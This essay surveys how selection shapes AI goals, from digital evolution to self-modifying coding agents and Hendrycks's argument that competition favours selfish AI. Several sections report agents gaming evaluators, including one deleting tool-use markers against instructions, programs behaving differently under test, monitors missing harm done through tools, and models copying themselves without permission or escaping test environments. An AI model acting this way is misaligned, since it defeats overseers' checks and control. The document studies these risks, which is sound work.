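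Earlier training also affects what a model learns from examples. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, found that two models with identical alignment training can adopt different values, depending on which documents about their intended behaviour they were trained on beforehand. The same good behaviour during training was compatible with more than one goal, as with the berry eaters, but in this case developers could influence which goal the model adopted.

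Some alignment training generalizes less well. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that examples of good behaviour alone are often not enough, and that training on cases similar to those in a test might not generalize far beyond that test. This partly supports Yudkowsky and Soares's suspicion that gradient descent produces many narrow habits, though the experiments with advice and stories show that some kinds of training generalize better.

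*The Evolution Argument Sucks* argues that direct evidence of this kind, even when poor, is much better than an analogy with evolution. That seems right for present models. No one could have learned from human evolution that giving advice would be better training than practising the test, because natural selection has no equivalent of explaining reasons to a model. The analogy also can't be used to estimate how often training will fail, since it rests on a single case whose similarities to AI training are disputed.

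Human evolution adds more evidence where direct tests are unavailable. Kutasov and colleagues cannot rule out dangerous behaviour in situations they did not test, and they do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to exploit its rewards. Nobody can safely give a model real power over people to see what it does. Claude 4's failure with tools is a small example of what the contraception argument predicts, since the freedom to use tools exposed a problem that conversations had not. Developers found the failure in fictional scenarios and retrained later models, but this depended on having a test that exposed it before it could do serious harm.

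## What evolved programs have pursued, and attempts to steer them

Developers can correct only the failures that their tests reveal, and a search can find candidates that exploit the tests themselves. Such a candidate, called an evaluator exploit, scores highly through a flaw in the evaluator without doing the intended task. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collected 32 stories of unexpected results from more than 50 researchers. Lehman and colleagues thought the most common surprise was probably that researchers had selected for something other than what they intended.

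Exploits are still common now that language models write the candidates. *Let the Barbarians In* (2025) and *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) report them in software for running language models, and Ganesan found four while testing his research agent, the Infinity Machine.

| What people wanted | What the evaluator measured | What the search produced | Source |
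|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated creatures that walk | Average speed over ten simulated seconds | Tall, rigid bodies that gained speed by falling over | Lehman and colleagues |
| A repaired sorting program | Whether the numbers in the output were in order | A program that always returned an empty list | Lehman and colleagues |
| Work spread evenly over a model's "experts" (its specialised parts) | Evenness of the load | A program that gave 97% of the experts no weight | *Let the Barbarians In* |
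| A rule for what a model keeps in a limited memory | Quality of the model's answers | A program that broke the memory limit | *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* |
| The smallest network that can add ten-digit numbers | Number of adjustable weights | A network with four of its five weights rewritten as constants | Ganesan |

In another case from Lehman and colleagues, a candidate deleted the files that held the correct answers. The evaluator then gave perfect scores to that candidate and to all the others.

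Charles Ofria's experiment is more worrying, because the exploit defeated a safeguard. He was studying small programs that copy themselves, and wanted to prevent mutations from making them copy faster. The system tested every mutant in a separate environment and deleted it if it copied faster than its parent. Copying speeds held steady for a while, then began to rise, because the test environment always supplied the same inputs and programs had evolved to stop copying when they received them. Ofria then gave the test the same random inputs as the main environment. Programs evolved that only sometimes performed the tasks that sped up their copying, which gave them a chance of passing the test and copying faster afterwards. He solved the problem by comparing each program with its ancestors as it ran.

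### Two exploits in modern systems

The Darwin Gödel Machine, whose coding agents edit their own code, produced an exploit when Zhang and colleagues used it to reduce how often its agents made up tool use. When its input was very long, the language model behind the agents sometimes wrote out a tool call and its result as ordinary text without running the tool. In one log, it wrote that six tests had passed, although it had run none.

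An agent earned up to one point per task for having no invented tool use in its logs, and up to one more for using tools in every call to the model. Its score was the average over three tasks. To detect invented tool use, the system logged special markers whenever a tool ran, then checked whether the same markers appeared in the model's text, as they would if the model were imitating a tool's output.

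During 150 iterations, one agent reached the maximum score of 2.0 by removing the code that logged the markers, which left the check with nothing to find. It had been instructed not to change the markers. The best agent without an exploit scored 1.67. Even its lineage included an attempt to delete invented tool use from the model's text, which stops later steps from relying on it but does not make the model run the tool.

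Oved and colleagues came across their exploit while comparing evolutionary methods. The task was to order 100 transactions so that the whole batch finished quickly, and the score was

1,000,000 / (1 + finishing time)

The evaluator checked that a schedule was a valid ordering of the transactions it contained, but not that it contained all of them. AdaEvolve's best program scheduled only one of the 100 transactions in each of three workloads. Its finishing time was 46 and its score was 21,277, about four times any earlier result. EvoX's best program scheduled all 300 transactions, with a finishing time of 227 and a score of 4,386. OpenEvolve's best program scored higher than EvoX's, at 4,973, because it left out about 45 transactions.

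### Why more search finds more flaws

Two of AdaEvolve's 40 runs found the one-transaction schedule. If each run has a 5% chance of finding it, the chance that at least one of k runs does is 1 − 0.95ᵏ, or 14% for three runs and 87% for 40. A single such run is enough to determine the result, because the search reports its best score and a schedule that does almost no work outscores any legitimate one.

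Within a run, selection then spreads the exploit, because the highest-scoring program is likely to become a parent. In their later study of token budgets, Oved and colleagues found a run in which the 69 best distinct programs all used the same exploit. Three of their five evaluators accepted programs that skipped most of the task. On a task about sending data cheaply between computers, the evaluator calculated the cost from network data that the program had submitted, so a program could understate its cost. Running the program again gave the same false cost, and only a comparison with the original network revealed the exploit.

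Longer runs can also make things worse. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks. The agents could see tests of single features, such as joining two tables in a database or grouping its rows. Hidden tests combined these features, as real users would. The measure was

gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed

The agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but more search did not eliminate the gap, and the worst gaps often grew. One agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up stored answers to the test inputs. A gap can also come from an ordinary bug, since a program can implement each feature properly and still fail when the features interact. Stronger models had smaller gaps, as one would expect if many of the failures were ordinary bugs.

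### An exploit is not yet a goal

A program that exploits its evaluator isn't necessarily pursuing a high score. The scheduler contains nothing that represents the evaluator, and it would skip 99 transactions even if nobody were scoring it. Ofria's programs got past one test after another, but each program only had to inherit a reaction that had helped its ancestors survive.

The agent that removed the markers is a less clear case. According to a comment in its new code, the code recorded tool use in a structured format instead of text markers. The change could have been a sincere attempt to tidy the logs, but selection would reward it either way.

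*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how safety tests fail, recommends that anyone who reports an exploit say whether the behaviour persists after developers close the loophole. But if the search continues after the repair, a second exploit may only show that the search is still selecting for the score. To test for a lasting goal, researchers would have to take one finished system, stop selecting, and give it tasks in which the old exploit fails but a different one would work. A system that pursued high scores would look for the new exploit instead of repeating the old one out of habit.

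Language-model agents can reason openly about their scores. One of Ganesan's agents, searching telescope data for signs of planets, wrote that "extra credit lies in uncapped single events and duo transits" and submitted 279 such claims. It was clearly pursuing the score, but it had been assigned to do so, and the aim may have ended with the run.

Training can make such a tendency last longer. *EvalSafetyGap* cites a test in which the language model DeepSeek-V3 exploited flaws 0.6% of the time, compared with 13.9% for R1-Zero, a related model trained with reinforcement learning. This is a single comparison within one family of models, but R1-Zero's tendency is in its weights, so it could carry over to new tasks.

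### Safety lost during self-modification

An agent can also become less safe without exploiting anything, because most scores don't measure how it responds to harmful requests. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) measured safety before and after agents changed their memories, workflows or the model itself. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested seven models whose memories contained only records of harmless tasks. *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (2026) tracked three models as they trained themselves.

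| Change to the agent | Measure | Before | After | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lessons from past coding tasks added to memory | Harmful requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | Shao and colleagues |
| Workflow improved by automated search | Harmful requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | Shao and colleagues |
| 500 steps of self-training | Harmful requests refused | 96–99% | 70–75% | *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* |
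| Records of harmless web tasks added to GPT-4o's memory | Harmful requests carried out | 37% | 51% | Zhao and colleagues |

The improved workflow looked safe. It had the model answer three times, then combined the answers or chose among them. When the request was harmful, this last step could favour a working attack over a harmless sketch because the attack was more detailed.

The records in memory, by contrast, showed the agent how to complete tasks but never when to refuse one. GPT-4o carried out 51% of the harmful requests with the records and 38% when Zhao and colleagues replaced them with extra instructions of the same length, so the length of the input did not cause the higher rate. Adding records of refusals made the agents safer, but they then refused some harmless requests too.

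Of the changes in the table, only the workflow came from a search that scored whole candidates and selected among them. In the Price equation, a trait can become rarer through selection, if it goes with low fitness, or without selection, if copying and editing tend to damage it. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) emphasises selection, arguing that it removes safety features because they lower fitness. The paper also calculates, but does not measure, that losing 1% per generation would remove about 40% of an agent's safety in 50 generations (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61). In the self-training models, refusals fell by 15 to 20 percentage points in the first 200 steps, which was most of the total drop, and later levelled off. An agent's memory can also make it less safe without any selection.

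The size of the loss depends heavily on the choice of tests. *SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) reports that self-modified personal assistants failed 43.9% of safety tests, while unmodified ones failed none. But the procedure looked for tests that the unmodified assistants would pass. Across all 3,435 attempts, modified assistants failed 32% of the time and unmodified ones 24%. Even that difference may be too large, since the procedure kept revising the tests to find failures that only the modified assistants made.

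Simple fixes have only partly restored agents' refusals. Telling an agent to treat its memories as references and decide for itself raised its refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%. *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (2026) found reports of declining safety for every kind of self-modification it examined, and describes it as an open question whether such a system can stay safe with no human involved.

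### Hidden scores and protected rules

One defence is to judge a candidate by a test that the search could not have adapted to. Ganesan's agents see a public score, but when a task has hidden data, a score they cannot see decides which results count. Zhang and colleagues hid the code that checked for made-up tool use, and found that exploits were more common when agents could read it. But hiding the code did not prevent the exploit that removed the markers.

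A hidden test becomes less useful once it helps to choose the parents. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) describes a system in which a second agent inspects every successful candidate and bars exploits from becoming parents. If this inspector catches 95% of exploits and the search produces 100, about five will get through, and their inflated scores will make them likely parents. The search then selects for exploits that the inspector cannot recognise, much as Ofria's test selected for programs that behaved differently under test. A final test that is not used in selection avoids this problem, unless developers keep restarting the search until a program passes.

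Tests can also be too noisy to guide each change. In *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026), a more cautious rule for accepting updates made agents change less often but didn't make their choices more accurate. It halved the rate of harmful updates, from 12.4% to 6.2%, but missed 16.5% of improvements. The tests used to choose updates agreed with results on new tasks only about 56% of the time.

An evaluator can be wrong whether or not it is hidden. In one of Ganesan's runs, an agent wrote the evaluator for the problem of sorting 31 numbers with as few comparisons as possible. The agent got the scoring backwards, so a solution with 179 comparisons would have ranked below the record of 180, and none of the automatic checks detected the error.

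Reading what agents write is an additional check that takes little effort. For two of the four exploits Ganesan found, the agents had described the trick in their own reports before he found it in the scores. Das and colleagues built a monitor that reads an agent's reasoning, and it caught 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught only 55% of harmful outputs when the agents had modified their tools, because the reasoning could look harmless while the tool did the damage.

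Developers can also put the rules and the evaluator out of the agents' reach. An instruction is not enough, as the deleted markers showed. Ganesan keeps the grading code where agents cannot write to it, and his system rejects any edit that changes a protected file. *Let the Barbarians In* reports that exploits were more frequent and more subtle when a language model could rewrite whole files than when it could make only limited edits. But software has to enforce such limits. In the memory experiment, OpenEvolve marked which part of the program the model could change but did not block edits outside it.

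### Four value statements

Protected rules can forbid some actions but leave most decisions open. *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen, 2026) tested whether a short statement of values affects those decisions. An agent using Claude Opus 5 improved a program over 15 sessions of up to 30 minutes each, keeping only its saved code and notes between sessions. The system restored the original values and safety rules before each session, so the agent could not gradually rewrite them.

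The four statements came from Shalom Schwartz's theory of human values, which arranges values in opposing pairs. Openness to change opposes conservation, which favours security and tradition. Self-enhancement, the pursuit of achievement and power, opposes self-transcendence, or concern for others. The statement for openness to change included an instruction to "prefer the bold transformation" over a small, safe one. Other agents received no values, or irrelevant text of similar length. Each version ran ten times on each of six tasks, including packing circles, matching product records and playing the game 2048.

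Liang and colleagues scored the final programs on problems that the agent had not seen. They report the difference

δ = chance that a run with the statement scores higher − chance that a run without values scores higher

With no ties, a run with the statement wins (1 + δ)/2 of the comparisons. These are the results for all six tasks together:

| Statement | δ | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | +0.38 | 69% |
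| Self-enhancement | +0.08 | 54% |
| Irrelevant text | −0.06 | 47% |
| Self-transcendence | −0.16 | 42% |
| Conservation | −0.27 | 37% |

The differences for self-enhancement and the irrelevant text could be due to chance. The effects also varied greatly between tasks. On a programming contest problem, every openness run beat every conservation run, and the two groups used different kinds of search algorithm. On 2048, openness made no clear difference, but even the irrelevant text lowered scores significantly, which is a reason to be cautious about results for single tasks.

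Liang and colleagues also let agents revise their own values, but only on the contest problem. This reduced the differences between the groups to about a third of what they had been, as openness runs got worse and conservation runs got better. The value statements grew to several times their original length and mostly turned into advice about the task.

The experiment shows that values written into the instructions can influence an agent while they remain there. Liang and colleagues did not remove the statements afterwards to see whether their effect lasted, so it is unclear whether the agent acquired those values. They also did not test whether any of the statements made agents more likely to exploit an evaluator or carry out a harmful request. They caution that a higher score does not make a value ethically better or an agent safe.

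They suggest that an outer evolutionary loop could select the value statements. Selecting for performance on tasks like these would tend to favour openness over conservation, and self-enhancement over self-transcendence, which won only 38% of direct comparisons between the two. Concern for others would then become rarer simply because it did not help agents write better programs.

### Bostrom on evolving good values

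In the experiments on self-modification, refusing harmful requests did not raise a candidate's fitness. Developers could instead make good behaviour part of the score, as Zhang and colleagues suggest for safety. *The Selfish Machine* compares this kind of selection to domestication, with people choosing AI systems for traits such as docility, obedience and non-aggression.

Bostrom considered evolving an AI's values in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). According to *Superintelligence 20*, part of an online reading guide to the book, the idea is attractive because evolution gave humans values that humans find desirable, so selecting for such values artificially might not be too hard. Bostrom raised two objections.

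One risk is that the winning program may satisfy the formal test without having the values its makers wanted. The exploits in simple programs are small examples of this. A test that captured everything people care about would solve the problem, but writing one requires the understanding of human values that developers hoped they wouldn't need.

Bostrom's other objection applies even if the selected program turns out well. An evolutionary search discards far more candidates than it keeps, and the discarded ones might suffer if they are enough like human minds. This is hardly a concern for transaction schedulers, but it becomes more serious as candidates become more like people. Better testing could also increase the suffering, because developers would have to threaten and tempt candidates, including those they later discard, to learn whether they stay honest.

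## Selection when nobody sets the criterion

A developer who threatens and tempts candidates still decides which of them to copy. This is artificial selection, in which people set the standard. In natural selection nobody sets one, and whatever survives and multiplies becomes more common. *The Selfish Machine* recounts a middle case that Darwin called "unconscious selection", in which people keep the animals they like best and gradually change the breed without planning to.

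### Tierra

The ecologist Thomas Ray argued in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (1991) that artificial selection "can never be as creative as natural selection", because the organisms cannot invent their own fitness functions. To let programs evolve without a score, he built Tierra, a simulated computer whose memory, the "soup", held 60,000 machine instructions. He put into it one program of 80 instructions that could only copy itself.

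The ancestor program measured its own length, copied itself one instruction at a time into free memory, and began again. According to Ray (1995), 48 of its instructions served only as markers, in twelve groups of four, that the program used to find its beginning, its end and its copying routine. Every copy had its own simulated processor, and random errors occasionally changed the code. Ray told the University of Delaware's *Messenger* that a "reaper" made room by removing the oldest programs or those that made the most errors. Nothing in the ancestor's code concerned other programs. A summary by the arts festival Ars Electronica describes only competition for memory.

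That competition was enough to favour some programs over others. A full soup holds 750 copies of the ancestor. Suppose an error produces a program of 70 instructions that can still copy itself. Copying time is roughly proportional to length, so the short program completes eight rounds of copying while the ancestor completes seven. If the reaper removes both kinds at the same rate, the ratio of short programs to ancestors doubles in that time. After 70 of the ancestor's rounds, the short programs have grown from one in 750 to a majority, although nobody wrote a rule favouring short programs.

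The review *Fundamental constraints to the logic of living systems* gives the order in which new ways of life appeared in Tierra: shorter, faster programs, then parasites, then hyper-parasites and immunity, and later cooperation. The parasites exploited the way Tierran programs find code. To jump, a program searches outwards for the nearest group of markers that fits its own. Only the owner of a block of memory can write there, but its neighbours can run the code in it. A program that has lost its copying routine can therefore use a neighbour's, and it multiplies faster because it is shorter, though it cannot reproduce alone.

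Ray still chose much of the system, including the ancestor, the reaper and a set of 32 instructions designed to survive mutation. He suggested that evolving machine code could reach any level of complexity because similar instruction sets can express any computation. That does not follow, since a program can be expressible and still be nearly impossible to find. But Tierra does show that exploitation can evolve without a goal or any instruction to compete. Its parasites contained nothing that represented a host or an advantage over it.

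Ray ran Tierra on a simulated computer partly for safety. Code that evolved directly on a real computer might become a virus that was hard to eradicate because it kept changing, but the computer running Tierra treated its programs only as data.

### Hendrycks on competition between AI systems

Natural selection occurs wherever three conditions hold, according to the biologist Richard Lewontin: individuals vary, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread more than others. Neither these conditions nor the Price equation, which describes evolutionary change mathematically, depends on DNA or a primordial soup. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that AI systems meet all three conditions. Companies adapt agents to different jobs, base new versions on old ones or imitate a rival's, and drop the versions that do badly. A model can resemble its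 predecessor without being a literal copy, because even a model trained from scratch can reuse the earlier model's design and data.

Hendrycks then argues that competition will favour selfish systems. By "selfish" he means behaviour that spreads a system's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends this, as when a male lion kills cubs that another male fathered. He imagines one company telling its agents not to break the law and another telling its agents not to get caught breaking it. The second company's agents have more options, so they tend to win. Companies also stop checking an agent's work after months without a mistake, because checking costs money. Once AI systems help to develop their successors, generations get shorter and people lose influence over the result. Less careful developers can take customers from a careful one, so one developer's caution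 does not solve the problem.

Whether the lawless agent wins depends on the penalties. Suppose breaking a rule earns $1 million and carries a 10% chance of detection. With a fine below $10 million, breaking the rule pays on average, and companies that use the lawless agent grow faster. With a higher fine, the same competition favours the law-abiding agent. Hendrycks allows for this and recommends regulation and other institutions as well as work on the agents' own motives.

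Hendrycks also defines selfishness broadly. His definition can include an AI that takes over a person's job, and *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) applies the term to AIs that help people develop more intelligent but less interpretable AIs. Selection for selfishness in this sense is easy to find, but it is weak evidence for the traits he fears most, such as deception and the pursuit of power.

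### Breeding and domestication

In their reply, *The Selfish Machine*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions, but point out that these do not specify who or what does the selecting. Hendrycks had set aside the difference between natural and artificial selection as unimportant to the theory. Boudry and Friederich answer that it determines which traits spread. People bred many kinds of dog for meekness and obedience, and killed aggressive animals or kept them from breeding. Such breeding meets Lewontin's conditions but produced the opposite of selfishness.

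One test for domestication is whether people control reproduction. House cats are only partly domesticated because most choose their own mates. AI systems pass easily, since GPT-5 came from its developers' decisions and not from GPT-4 competing in the wild. Domesticated systems can still be dangerous, though. People bred dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for lethality while fully controlling their reproduction.

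Boudry and Friederich also argue that market competition need not make a technology more dangerous. Air travel became safer while airlines competed, because passengers wanted safety and regulators demanded it. They concede that AI is harder to regulate, since it has many more uses and its workings are opaque. Opacity weakens the comparison more than they allow, because passengers all find out when a plane crashes, but a developer loses no customers over a bad disposition that never shows up in tests.

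They also consider the objection that a clever AI would hide its selfishness from its breeders. They reply that this objection assumes the selfishness it is meant to explain, and that nobody has given a compelling reason to expect deception to build up over generations without developers noticing and selecting against it. Ofria's self-copying programs suggest such a reason, because they evolved to slow down only when tested, although they had no motives to hide. Unlike today's AI models, the programs controlled their own reproduction, but the only other thing this process required was a test that missed something.

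Boudry adds in *What Does AI Want?* that a language model's future spread does not depend at all on how well it deceives anyone. This is too strong, because developers keep and copy the models that users prefer, and, as Hendrycks notes, a model can win users merely by appearing useful.

### From breeding to running wild

In *Evolvable AI* (2026), the biologist Viktor Müller, the AI researcher Luc Steels and the biologist Eörs Szathmáry distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the standard and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments. They warn that AI development may be moving towards ecosystem scenarios.

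One of Müller and colleagues' examples is the Darwin Gödel Machine, whose agents vary and inherit changes to their own code. Boudry examines it in detail in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* and replies that people write the benchmarks that determine which agents have offspring. Müller and colleagues also argue that when developers publish a model's weights, many users, hobbyists and competitors can copy and change it, so no single breeder controls selection. Boudry compares this to the thousands of farmers who shaped medieval crops without a common plan, and thinks that varied tastes make a single selfish type less likely. His comparison no longer applies once the systems copy themselves, because people are then no longer deciding what to copy.

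There is evidence that some AI systems can replicate themselves. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) cite a 2025 study in which AI systems replicated without an explicit prompt, and a 2026 study in which models made unauthorised copies of themselves by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. A commenter on *What Does AI Want?* pointed to an incident in which agents running OpenAI models reportedly escaped a test environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face.

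Müller and colleagues accept that the self-copying is not yet a result of evolution. Selection cannot act on exact copies of a model because they do not differ, and *The Selfish Machine* notes that most computer viruses have the same limitation. An ecosystem would need copies that change, pass the changes on, and spread or disappear without anyone's approval. The Darwin Gödel Machine already produces heritable changes, and the self-copying models have reproduced without permission. A system that combined these two abilities outside human control would meet all of the conditions.

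Repeated clean-ups could make such a population harder to remove, much as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Suppose 100 of a million running copies have a heritable ability to hide. Each clean-up removes 99.9% of the ordinary copies but only half of those that can hide, and the survivors then multiply back to a million.

| Stage | Ordinary copies | Copies that can hide | Share that can hide |
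|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first clean-up | 999,900 | 100 | 0.01% |
| After the first clean-up | 1,000 | 50 | 4.8% |
| After regrowth | 952,400 | 47,600 | 4.8% |
| After the second clean-up | 950 | 23,800 | 96% |

Boudry agrees that escaped systems would be hard to eradicate, and thinks an escape is likely at some point. He expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, with well-behaved AI systems helping the defenders. He notes that parasites rarely exterminate their hosts. He admits that humans are an exception among predators, since our ancestors drove several large species to extinction, but replies that those animals had no intelligent allies. A reader of his essay added that feral dogs still wag their tails. Escaped AI systems would likewise start with the dispositions people had trained into them, though selection would gradually remove any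 that slowed their spread.

Both sides want to keep self-replicating agents out of the wild. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, one of the institutes behind *Evolvable AI*, reports the recommendation that people keep "absolute and complete" central control over AI reproduction. Such control is hard to reconcile with publishing model weights, which anyone can then copy. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, add that regulators cannot enforce the distinction between breeding and an ecosystem until they can measure when a system has moved from one to the other.

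### When the AI is the breeder

People could also lose control without blind selection taking over. Boudry and Friederich expect that a highly intelligent AI would plan its own improvement instead of leaving it to chance. This supports their case against Hendrycks, but it loses the reassurance of the dog comparison, which came from people doing the choosing.

Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, model this third possibility. In each generation the environment is in one of two states, and only individuals that chose the matching action reproduce. If the first state has probability p, a lineage grows fastest when a share p of its members choose the first action. When a share f choose it instead, the loss in average logarithmic growth per generation is

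p ln(p/f) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − f))

With p = 0.7 and f = 0.5, the loss is 0.082, or about 8% less growth per generation.

Lo and Zhao compare natural selection alone, selection with inherited learning, and agents that also generate and test variants of themselves. When learning is effective enough, the self-directed agents adapt fastest. But if their evaluator wrongly puts p at 0.5, more search brings them to 0.5 sooner and keeps them there, while their measured performance improves. Natural selection acts on actual reproduction, so it can correct the error, but only slowly. A lineage with the right behaviour would need about 112 generations on average to grow from 1% to 99% of the population.

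The correction is welcome in this model only because the intended objective is growth. If people want AI systems to be honest or to accept being switched off, selection by actual reproduction would still push them towards whatever traits spread.

### Clune's worry about a sudden start

Researchers could also start blind selection deliberately. Clune feared that they might copy nature's brutal competition to speed up an AI-generating algorithm. This might produce an AI with human vices such as violence and deception, because these helped it survive in its simulated world. Some people would have a reason to use such competition if they merely believed it was a faster route to general AI.

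Clune's largest concern specific to this approach was that researchers would be deliberately trying to start a runaway process. An open-ended search might produce little of interest for years, then suddenly produce much more with the same amount of computation once someone added a missing ingredient. A scientist could start an experiment, go to bed, and learn later that it had worked. Clune thought this unlikely to happen soon and expected to see signs of much progress first. But he also thought it possible that nobody would believe such a system was in sight until it appeared, which makes those signs a less reliable warning.

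Progress since 2019 has been gradual. Systems that generate their own tasks have become more capable, but most of SPADE's variety still came from human writing. This supports Clune's view that a sudden start was not close when he wrote. However, he also expected gradual progress before a sudden start, so this progress does not show that one is far off now.

Clune published the idea despite these dangers because he thought society would probably explore a faster route to AI anyway, and that people should have time to prepare. He urged researchers working on such algorithms to do safety research themselves.

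### What each kind of selection assures about goals

Breeding ensures that the surviving systems behaved acceptably in the ways their breeders checked. Müller and colleagues stress that breeders of complex AI can judge only its behaviour, which makes rare disasters hard to find. To have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in a million uses, a developer needs about three million realistic tests. Boudry replies that dog breeders also worked from visible traits for thousands of years. But a dog that turns vicious can harm only a few people before its owner stops it, so dog breeders could tolerate discovering such failures afterwards. The main advantage of breeding is that people can change the standard when they find a mistake, provided they have not lost control because of it.

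Natural selection ensures only that the survivors are good at persisting and spreading. Like Tierra's parasites, they may have no goals. Any goals they do have must have been compatible with spreading under past conditions. Those conditions may include having to be useful to people, for as long as people control the computers. That reason to be useful disappears once the systems can obtain computing power without human approval.

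An AI that directs its own evolution passes on whatever traits its evaluator rewards. If its goals are good and its evaluator is accurate, it could preserve those goals more carefully than any human breeder. But selection cannot produce either condition, so people would have to establish both before giving up control.
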